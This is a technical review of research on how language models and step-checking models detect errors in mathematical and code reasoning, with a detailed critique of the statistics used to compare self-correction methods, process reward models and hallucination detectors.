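A solution to a mathematics problem can contain a false step and still end with the right answer, so a detector that checks only the answer misses some errors. Researchers have tried three ways of checking the steps. In self-correction, a model reviews its own solution and may change it. A critic is a model prompted or trained to find mistakes in a solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step.

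Papers measure a detector's benefit by how much accuracy rises after revision, how often the detector picks a correct solution out of several, or how often it finds the first wrong step. Only the last measure tests error detection directly, but many early claims relied on the other two.

### Models that revise their own answers

Results from two 2023 methods, RCI and Reflexion, seemed to show that models improve their answers by reviewing them. In both methods, the model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again with the review in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reproduced the gains using the original procedure, which stops as soon as the answer matches the reference. They then removed this check, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per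 cent, with at most two rounds of revision.

| Model and dataset | First answer | Reference decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If the reference answer decides when the model stops revising, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, and each new attempt is another guess that can only raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2 per cent of them wrong. Guessing at random among the other four options, without repeats, would correct half of these errors within two guesses and raise accuracy to 87.9 per cent. The reviews raised it to 89.7 per cent, so guessing could explain nearly all of the gain.

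Without the reference, revision helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, fixes a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, it gains when

$$r(1-a) > s\,a$$

A model that fixes 30 per cent of its errors can spoil up to 10 per cent of its right answers without lowering its overall accuracy if it starts at 75 per cent accuracy, but only 1.6 per cent if it starts at 95 per cent. More accurate models therefore need to be much better at recognising when to leave an answer unchanged.

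The evidence that revision lowers accuracy is strong for GPT-3.5 and for Llama-2, which fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent on GSM8K. The evidence is weak for GPT-4-Turbo, which lost half a point on each dataset, or one question out of 200, with the most favourable of three review prompts.

Huang and colleagues traced other gains to unequal sampling. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies and two rounds of debate, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7 to 83.0 per cent. But this setup generates nine responses per question, and a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2 per cent. The original study had compared debate with a majority vote over only three responses, which scored 82.5 per cent when Huang and colleagues re-ran it.

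A third gain came from a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine (2023) task, a model writes a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44 to 67 per cent. The first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, but the review prompt instructed the model to identify missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

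*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same faults across the literature. It found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Some Self-Refine prompts gave the model mislabelled worked examples for its first answer but proper instructions for the revision.

The survey's exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately. Kamoi and colleagues also found wide agreement that models can revise well when they receive reliable feedback, so their weakness is in finding errors. They also criticize negative studies, noting that most work on self-correction, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple review prompts that could be improved.

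### What training added

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that trains models on their own attempts at correction. SCoRe first teaches the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first close to what it would have written before training. It then trains both answers together, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Without these measures, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and leave it unchanged.

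The paper reports that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on the MATH competition problems. This figure compares two changes in accuracy:

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The untrained model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and the trained model gained 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A model that never changed its answers would improve on the untrained model by 11.2 points on the same measure.

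Revision still helped the trained model, which corrected 29 wrong answers on the 500 test problems and made 7 correct ones wrong. The same model trained only to answer well the first time reached 61.8 per cent, 2.6 points below the model trained to revise. SCoRe also passed the equal-sampling test that debate had failed. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions added 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions added 10.5.

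#### Reasoning models

Newer models often check their work within long chains of reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located every candidate answer in the reasoning of eight such models on five mathematics datasets. More than 90 per cent of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The final answers were still 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates.

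The figure of 90 per cent is a poor measure of error detection, because a model should confirm an answer that is right. The gain in accuracy is more useful. If 80 per cent of first answers were right, a gain of 3 points would mean that checking removed about 15 per cent of the errors. Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after a complete answer appears, which leaves out any mistakes that a model catches earlier. They propose stopping the checks early, which saves 24.5 per cent of the tokens but loses up to 2.9 points of accuracy, about as much as checking gains.

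Other recent studies also find limited benefits from correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that correction methods, including some with outside help, improve accuracy on complex tasks but add little to reasoning models and take a lot of time. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to repair.

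*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) is more favorable to prompting. It examined 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and found that a prompt for richer reflection could help. But because the test included only wrong answers, it can't show how many right answers the same prompt would change to wrong ones, which was also the problem with RCI and Reflexion.

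### How step checkers learn what a wrong step is

PRMs need labels for individual steps. For PRM800K (2023), human annotators marked each step of solutions to MATH problems. Because manual annotation takes a lot of expert time, Math-Shepherd (2024) labels steps automatically. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the reference answer. In a common version with eight continuations, a step counts as correct if at least one succeeds.

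*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how this rule can count false steps as correct and sound steps as wrong. A model may notice a false step and recover, or it may make a new mistake after a sound one. Suppose it recovers from a false step 20 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83 per cent, so the false step will probably count as correct. If a problem is so hard that a sound step leads to the right answer only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8$, or 66 per cent, so the sound step will probably count as wrong.

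*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested process reward models (PRMs) on errors marked by people. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models and cover problems from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). A checker must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on each label, and about 30 per cent of solutions were discarded for lack of agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

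The score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything gets 0 rather than the 50 a simple average would give. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5 out of 100, and four other published PRMs scored between 26.6 and 42.1. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

Critics did better, even though they were general models given only a prompt. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. The open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 by majority vote over eight attempts. The two OpenAI models had one attempt each, so QwQ-32B-Preview's lead over GPT-4o does not come from an equal comparison.

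### Picking a good answer without finding the error

Papers on process reward models (PRMs) usually report best-of-N accuracy, which is measured by having a model write N solutions, letting the PRM pick one, and checking its final answer. A PRM therefore gets credit for choosing a solution with false steps as long as the final answer is right. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, human annotators found errors in 3.5 per cent of those for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH.

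Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different step labels and compared both measures:

| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Automatic, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
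| Judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

A majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no PRM, scored 66.2, higher than all four PRMs. Training on human labels gave the best error detection with the smallest dataset, and the advantage extended to olympiad problems even though the annotators had labelled only MATH problems.

The two automatically labelled PRMs failed in different ways on OlympiadBench. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data approved 94 per cent of sound solutions but located only 7 per cent of the errors. The one trained on the team's own data located 13 per cent of the errors but approved only 41 per cent of sound solutions. One would expect these results if the Math-Shepherd data labelled false steps as correct and the team's data labelled sound steps as wrong.

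Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the PRMs in the last three rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. That reversal is fragile, because best-of-8 accuracy differs by only one point between the second and fourth rows, and more than two thirds of the difference comes from one of the seven datasets, Minerva Math. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 accuracy hardly distinguishes these PRMs, although their ability to find errors differs greatly.

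A comparison of two larger models supports this. One scores only whole solutions, and the other is the team's new PRM. They scored 68.9 and 69.3 on best-of-8, but 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. The whole-solution model was at a disadvantage in finding errors because it had to score unfinished solutions, but the best-of-8 results did not show the gap at all.

How a PRM's step scores are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, which suits PRMs trained on human labels. For PRMs trained on automatic labels, they found that using only the last step's score worked much better. Some published PRMs might therefore have done better against majority voting if their scores had been combined differently.

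Better error detection can still help in choosing answers. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a Skywork process reward model (PRM) scored 47.2 at finding errors on MATH problems, compared with 23.4 for Math-Shepherd. When the PRMs guided a search for solutions, Skywork led by 10 to 13 points with a weak Mistral model writing the steps, but by only 1 to 4 points with a stronger Qwen model.

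Whether a PRM beats majority voting can also depend on which model generates the solutions. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces a PRM for logic problems. With eight solutions to choose from, the PRM beat majority voting on six of seven datasets when Qwen generated the solutions. When Llama generated them, majority voting did better on four of the seven.

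### Scores that rise without better detection

Most steps in a typical solution are correct, so a checker can score well by approving nearly everything. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that process reward models (PRMs) learn this bias from their training data, since even failed solutions often contain many sound steps before the first error. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, the PRM Math-Shepherd gave credit for every repetition of a valid step, and so ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of nine models for reasoning quality.

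Accuracy on unbalanced data can overstate an improvement in error detection. *LUCID* (2026), which presents a correction method, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in rating PRM800K steps from 79.0 to 85.7 per cent. But 91.6 per cent of those steps were sound, so approving all of them would have scored higher than either. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1 to 58.3 per cent. GPT-5-mini had been rejecting too many sound steps, and the correction mostly shifted its threshold for approving a step. *LUCID* reports all of these figures, so readers can see how little detection improved.

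ProcessBench scores can also depend on a threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for the Skywork PRMs by maximising F1 on the benchmark's own GSM8K portion. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) did the same for several models and also used that portion to choose each model's scoring method. The GSM8K score makes up a quarter of the average used to compare the models.

### Finding errors in stronger models' proofs

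Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 critics and PRMs on harder material. The team, from Salesforce, had no checker of its own in the comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. The table compares scores for finding the first error:

| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
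|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 69.7 |

Llama's score comes from accepting nearly every solution as correct. The published averages imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the error-free solutions and located about 1 per cent of the errors.

Qwen's PRM scored less than half as high as it had on ProcessBench, but several conditions changed at once. The problems were harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the labels were stricter, because a true step counted as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRM as significantly worse than guessing, which they assume would score 50. But a guesser would have to name the right step, so with about nine steps per solution, one that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at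 random would score about 10. The PRM still found some errors, although far fewer than expected from its earlier score.

GPT-5 ranked first among the critics under both prompts, but the order of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the prompt. When asked directly for the first wrong step, o4-mini scored 57.6 and Gemini 52.5. When asked to judge every step, with the first one judged wrong counted as the answer, o4-mini scored 53.4 and Gemini 62.8.

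Extra computation helped when it was used for longer reasoning, which raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, from 61.5 to 74.6 at labelling individual steps. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, although voting had beaten debate at producing answers.

#### Checking one's own proofs

Gemini missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. Pandit and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder for any model to spot.

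They also find that models label a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a checker that approved every step would agree with the human labels on exactly the steps that were right, so the two shares would be equal. The result shows that the models check better than that, but it doesn't establish that checking is easier.

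GPT-5 was among the strongest models at the time of this test, but models have since become much better at mathematics, so the low scores from 2025 may not apply to the best checkers now. The comparison of checkers on easy and hard material is more likely to remain useful, because a new checker could do just as well on ProcessBench and still fail on the proofs that people most need to check.

### Code and the value of running it

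Programs can be run against tests, which removes much of the uncertainty about labels, but incomplete tests can miss errors. For example, a function meant to return the absolute value of a number would pass a test on 3 if it returned its input unchanged, and would fail only on a negative number.

Tests also make it legitimate for a model to stop revising when its answer is right, since someone who asks for a program often has tests for it. The gain is inflated only if the procedure uses the hidden tests used for grading. Kamoi and colleagues count revision with a code interpreter among the fair methods, and found broad agreement that it improves results. Fewer studies show that it beats writing several programs independently and keeping one that passes the tests.

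After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro could improve its code without running it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its accuracy rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 per cent on the second. Revision fixed about 25 programs and broke about 5. Before training, revision raised accuracy from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent. The training problems came from a different dataset, so the skill transferred to some extent.

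The same experiment shows why a repair test needs to include the model's own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of wrong and right programs. It repaired 59.8 per cent of faulty programs written by another model, compared with 60.6 per cent for SCoRe, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent. Testing only the other model's programs would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

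*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) retested o3-mini on 26 coding tasks that it had failed, using one prompt that described what was wrong with its reasoning and one that didn't. The model solved one additional task with each prompt, leaving 24 unsolved. The study nevertheless calls self-correction effective, because the revised reasoning scored better for qualities such as coherence.

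## Random variation and the size of a real difference

A fair comparison with sound labels still gives a slightly different margin each time someone repeats it. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a bootstrap interval. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the AUROC. After 1,000 or more such draws, they report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. The interval covers some sources of chance and misses others:

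| What could have turned out differently | Does the interval cover it? |
|---|---|
| The questions in the test set | Yes |
| The answer under test and any extra samples | Only noise that is independent from one question to the next |
| The judge's verdicts | Only random slips, not a consistent lean |
| The division into training and test data | Only the test questions, not the effect on training |
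| The random starting weights of a probe | No |

Each test question has its own randomly sampled answers and its own verdict from the judge, so the scores that the bootstrap resamples already include independent noise from both. The bootstrap can't measure the effect of anything that shifts the scores on many questions together, such as a new version of the judge or an unlucky training set. Li and colleagues are more cautious about their own intervals and list sampled answers, labels, seeds and hardware among the sources of variation they leave out. They used a single random seed throughout.

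### The error on one AUROC

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both score above one right answer, and $Q_2$ the chance that one wrong answer scores above two right ones.

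Suppose a model gets 12 of 200 questions right and a detector has an AUROC of 0.70. Then $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. The numerator is 0.21 + 9.06 + 0.95 = 10.22, the denominator is 188 × 12 = 2,256, and the standard error is 0.067. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83.

Most of that error comes from having only 12 right answers. Adding more wrong answers could bring it no lower than 0.064, while 200 questions split evenly between right and wrong answers would give 0.037. The total number of questions is a poor guide to precision when one group is small.

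Li and colleagues' intervals for perplexity on Llama-3.2-3B are wider on smaller test sets. The interval runs from 0.81 to 0.85 on TriviaQA (1,964 answers), from 0.46 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA (154 answers), and from 0.30 to 0.77 on HumanEval (33 answers).

A tiny test set can also affect an average without anyone noticing. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, all 17 of Li and colleagues' scores are multiples of 1/128. This would happen if the test set contained 64 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, since a tie counts as half. Such a test set would have at most 65 answers, yet there were 996 test answers from the same dataset for Llama-3.2-3B. These Qwen3-8B scores range from 0.52 to 0.97 and make up an eighth of each detector's question-answering average. Without them, SAPLMA's lead over MIND on that model shrinks from 0.055 to 0.009, and self-evaluation drops from second place to fourth.

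### Comparing two detectors on the same questions

Two detectors tested on the same answers share much of their luck. If the test set happens to contain many mistakes that the model made confidently, both will probably score lower than usual, and the gap between them will change less than either score. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

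where $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. A paired bootstrap takes care of this automatically. It calculates both AUROCs on each resample of the questions and records the difference.

Gabriel and Wang used this test to compare first-token confidence with semantic agreement on 1,000 questions from each dataset. The *p*-value is the share of 1,000 resamples in which first-token confidence did not perform better.

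| Dataset and model | Lead of first-token confidence | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 0.067 | < 0.001 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.003 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.031 | 0.014 |

For the last row, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives each detector a standard error of about 0.015. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.022 and the *p*-value about 0.08. The paired test gives 0.014 because it removes the random variation the detectors share.

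With 1,000 questions, the leads of 0.028 or more in the table were significant and those of 0.016 or less were not. The *p*-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.012 for the difference, so a lead of 0.01 would need nearly 6,000 questions to reach two standard errors. Running six tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With the usual correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by six, only the two clearest results on PopQA remain significant.

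Many papers print an interval for each detector and leave readers to check for overlap. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 detectors on seven datasets and found that on every dataset, the leader's interval overlapped a rival's. They rightly conclude that close rankings are uncertain, but overlap doesn't show that two detectors are equal. Suppose two detectors score 0.82 and 0.78, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their intervals overlap, but if their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7, the interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero.

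Pawar and colleagues also report a significance test for each detector, but only of whether the detector separates right from wrong answers at all. Two detectors can both pass it without any evidence that one is better than the other.

### A rank reversal between two small models

Mittal and Mittal conclude that detector rankings "actively invert" between two 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives each detector's AUROC on 200 TriviaQA questions, with its bootstrap interval.

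| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

The evidence for an inversion is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four detectors and $d$ as each one's change in rank, it is

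$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{4(4^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(4+4+1+9)}{60} = -0.80$$

With four detectors, a correlation of −0.80 between two rankings could easily arise by chance. There are only 24 possible orders. Compared with any fixed ranking, four of those orders give −0.80 or lower and another four give 0.80 or higher, so two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. A perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur one time in twelve.

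The ranks also depend on tiny differences. SelfCheckGPT leads token probabilities by 0.005 on Llama, and semantic entropy leads them by 0.005 on Qwen. If the two methods in each pair swapped ranks, the correlation would be zero.

Under these labels, Llama also had only 12 right answers and Qwen only 5. Qwen's 5 right and 195 wrong answers form 975 right-wrong pairs, and the gap between the best and worst detectors on that model is about 35 of them. A single right answer could account for the whole gap, because it appears in 195 pairs. The bootstrap intervals for Qwen are also probably too narrow, because every resample draws its right answers from the same five.

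The exact-match rule probably rejected many correct answers, so better labels might have reduced the standard error as much as a larger test would have. If 60 of the 200 answers had been marked correct, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.70 would have been 0.038 instead of 0.067.

The largest gap in the table is on Llama, where word overlap scores 0.145 higher than semantic entropy. The intervals imply that this gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the two detectors' errors are independent. A paired test might find it significant, and anyone can run one on the per-question scores that Mittal and Mittal have released.

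They also predicted in advance that word overlap's score would fall inside the interval of at least one of the two meaning-based detectors, for at least half of the models. It did so for both models. But the test had very few right answers, which widened the intervals and made the prediction likely to hold. The results show only that this test could not distinguish word overlap from the other detectors, not that word overlap is as good as they are.

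Mittal and Mittal go further and say that published rankings from larger models do not carry over to small ones. Their correlation compares only two small models, so it doesn't measure agreement with any published ranking. In larger tests, detector rankings do change depending on which model produces the answers, but this experiment adds little evidence of that.

### Picking the best result

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a detector that are all equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the version with the best score will look about 0.046 better than it is. With two versions the overestimate would be 0.017, and with fifty it would be 0.067. A fresh test set would remove the overestimate, and the team's result would appear not to replicate even though nobody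 had made a mistake.

Versions tested on the same questions share part of their error, which reduces the winner's average lead over the group. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the lead falls from 0.046 to 0.025. This may be why Rathmayr and colleagues estimated an inflation of only 0.002 after scoring about 944 configurations, many of which were probably close variants of one another.

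*HalluScan* ranks combinations of six detectors, four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and three sets of 50 questions. The 54 combinations with a defined AUROC range from 0.307 to 0.915, and the paper takes this range as proof that choosing the right method matters. But on TruthfulQA, one of the three question sets, 93 per cent of the answers were wrong, so each model had only three or four right answers. With 46 wrong answers, 4 right ones and an AUROC of 0.65, the standard error is 0.13. If all 54 combinations had a true AUROC of 0.61 and independent errors of that size, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.91 on average and the lowest about 0.31. This calculation is rough, since the errors are not independent and estimates from the other question sets may be more precise. The combinations surely differ to some extent, but the range alone is not evidence of this.

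A paper can also base its headline improvement on its best run. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 31 features, most of them measures of uncertainty, and report a mean AUROC of 0.812 over five seeds. They report an improvement of 0.230 over semantic entropy, but calculated it from their best single run, which scored 0.825 and used a different type of classifier. The improvement calculated from the mean is 0.217.

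### Choosing which end of the scale means "wrong"

A detector that guesses has an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time. If researchers reverse its scores whenever that happens, its expected AUROC rises to 0.8 standard errors above 0.5.

Li and colleagues set the direction of each score in this way. The effect is negligible on a large dataset such as TriviaQA, where a guessing detector would average about 0.51. Their HumanEval scores for Llama-3.2-3B are all consistent with a test set of 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. The standard error for guessing is then 0.11, so a guessing detector would average 0.59. Perplexity and one version of SelfCheckGPT both scored 0.53 on that test, which gives no reason to think that either detected anything. They also set the direction before resampling for the bootstrap, so their intervals do not include the uncertainty from that choice.

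*HalluScan* reversed three of its six detectors after seeing that they tended to score right answers higher. For semantic entropy, its explanation is that small models may agree on popular misconceptions but phrase correct answers in varied ways. For the other two, a judge model and a method that checks claims against retrieved text, it reports that the scores were nearly uniform and barely separated right from wrong in either direction. The reversed retrieval method still ranked second among the 54 combinations, with 0.859 on one model's TruthfulQA answers, but chance is a likely explanation because so few of those answers were right.

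A baseline can look too weak if its score is used with the wrong sign. Bera and colleagues list an entropy measure called cluster entropy at 0.281, which is too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance on a test of about 1,100 answers. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.719 and become their strongest baseline, and the full method's lead over the best baseline would fall from 0.217 to 0.093. Reversing the sign after seeing the test results would be unfair in principle, but the training data could have settled the direction. The full method learned the direction of every feature from those data, but the single-feature baselines did not.

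### What repeated runs show

Bera and colleagues' five seeds gave AUROCs of 0.794, 0.815, 0.811, 0.817 and 0.825, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 and a difference of 0.03 between the best and worst. The interval printed beside the mean of 0.812, from 0.763 to 0.825, belongs to the lowest-scoring seed, so it is too low for the mean.

Each seed split the data into new training and test sets. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.016 from the test questions alone, which is more than the spread between seeds. The five runs are therefore weak evidence of how much the training itself varies. They also reuse the same answers from the same model, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the answers were sampled again.

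When Bera and colleagues tested smaller feature sets, most of the differences in score were within this spread. The full set scored 0.789, ten features scored 0.766 and four scored 0.780. Since all versions presumably used the same test questions, a paired test might detect differences smaller than the spread between seeds. Without such a test, the claim that many signals are essential is doubtful, because four features scored within 0.009 of the full set.

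Stable results can still be misleading. Bera and colleagues' AUROC fell from 0.81 on pooled data to a mean of 0.63 (range 0.54 to 0.75) when they trained and tested within each of their seven datasets. Smaller training sets explain some of the drop, but differences in error rates between datasets may also have raised the pooled score, as on RAGTruth, and running more seeds would not remove that effect.

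Pawar and colleagues report two sets of results for GPT-4.1-mini, and the second appears to come from a new set of answers. One detector they test, CoCoA SP, multiplies an answer's improbability by how much its meaning differs from other samples. Its score changed by at most 0.064 on five datasets, but on synthetic financial summaries it fell from 0.511 to 0.327, well below its original bootstrap interval of 0.42 to 0.60. Independent noise in the samples is unlikely to cause such a large change, so something that affected many questions at once, such as the labels or the generation settings, probably also differed.

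#### When the method of averaging picks the winner

Pawar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a detector trained on the rest. They then combined the results in two ways. On a set of 30 long questions, the choice changed the winner:

| Detector | Mean of five AUROCs | One AUROC over all 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 |
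| CoCoA SP | 0.683 | 0.728 |

The pooled scores are consistent with 14 answers in one class and 16 in the other, which gives 224 pairs with one answer from each class. With those counts, CoCoA SP's lead of 0.040 amounts to nine pairs. Averaging over folds compares only answers in the same fold, so it uses about 45 of the 224 pairs.

Pooling, however, compares scores across folds, which can lower the AUROC of a trained detector. Each fold trains a new classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. On SQuAD, with GPT-5.4 as the answering model, pooling lowered the AUROC of three trained detectors by 0.085 to 0.090 and changed that of the eight that need no training by less than 0.01. CoCoA SP needs no training, so its pooled score is the better estimate. Gated Hybrid uses a trained classifier whenever all samples have the same meaning, so neither method is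 clearly right for it. With either method, 30 questions are too few to choose between the two detectors.

*HalluScan* reports a similar reversal. Self-evaluation scores higher than self-consistency, which measures agreement between samples, by 0.688 to 0.638 when all 600 answers are pooled. When each combination of model and question set is weighted equally, self-consistency scores higher, by 0.686 to 0.627. The paper attributes this to self-consistency's score of 0.932 on commonsense questions, where only five of the 200 answers were wrong.

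That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the results. One of the four models must have made all five errors, because the AUROC is undefined for the other three. Within that model, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.778. The 0.932 comes from pooling all four models, and 750 of its 975 pairs compare an error by one model with a right answer by another.

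## Publication incentives and who checks results

Researchers are more likely to write up a detector that did well in its first test than one that did badly, and reviewers are probably more likely to accept the paper. If so, published improvements will be overstated on average, even if every team runs an honest experiment.

Suppose many teams each test one new detector, and every detector truly beats the best baseline by 0.01 AUROC. Each measured advantage has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and only teams that measure an advantage of at least 0.02 publish. Then 31 per cent of the detectors would be published, with an average reported advantage of 0.033. A team that repeated one of these tests on new questions should expect an advantage of 0.01, and nearly a third of such repeats would find no advantage. If teams also tried several versions and reported the best, the reported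 advantages would exceed the true ones by even more.

It is hard to tell how closely real publishing follows this pattern, because much of what people say about incentives in machine learning is based on experience and anecdote.

### The pressure to come first

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, which proposes a way to correct published research, that pressure to set new benchmark records leads some researchers to take shortcuts or make errors. In *MLRC 2026*, an announcement by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the organisers write that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward studies that beat no record. Both groups know the review process well, but neither reports how often reviewers reject a detector for failing to beat the best existing one. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers two versions of a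 paper that differ only in whether the new method beats the best existing one or matches it.

Negative results are sometimes published. Janiak and colleagues reported one for effective rank at a major language-technology conference, although their paper also had a positive finding, that ROUGE labels are misleading.

Unsuccessful variants are even harder to study, because they usually leave no public trace. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their test set, and readers know this only because the paper disclosed it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that they fixed their probes' settings before looking at the RAGTruth and HaluBench test data. This is useful to know, but readers have to take it on trust.

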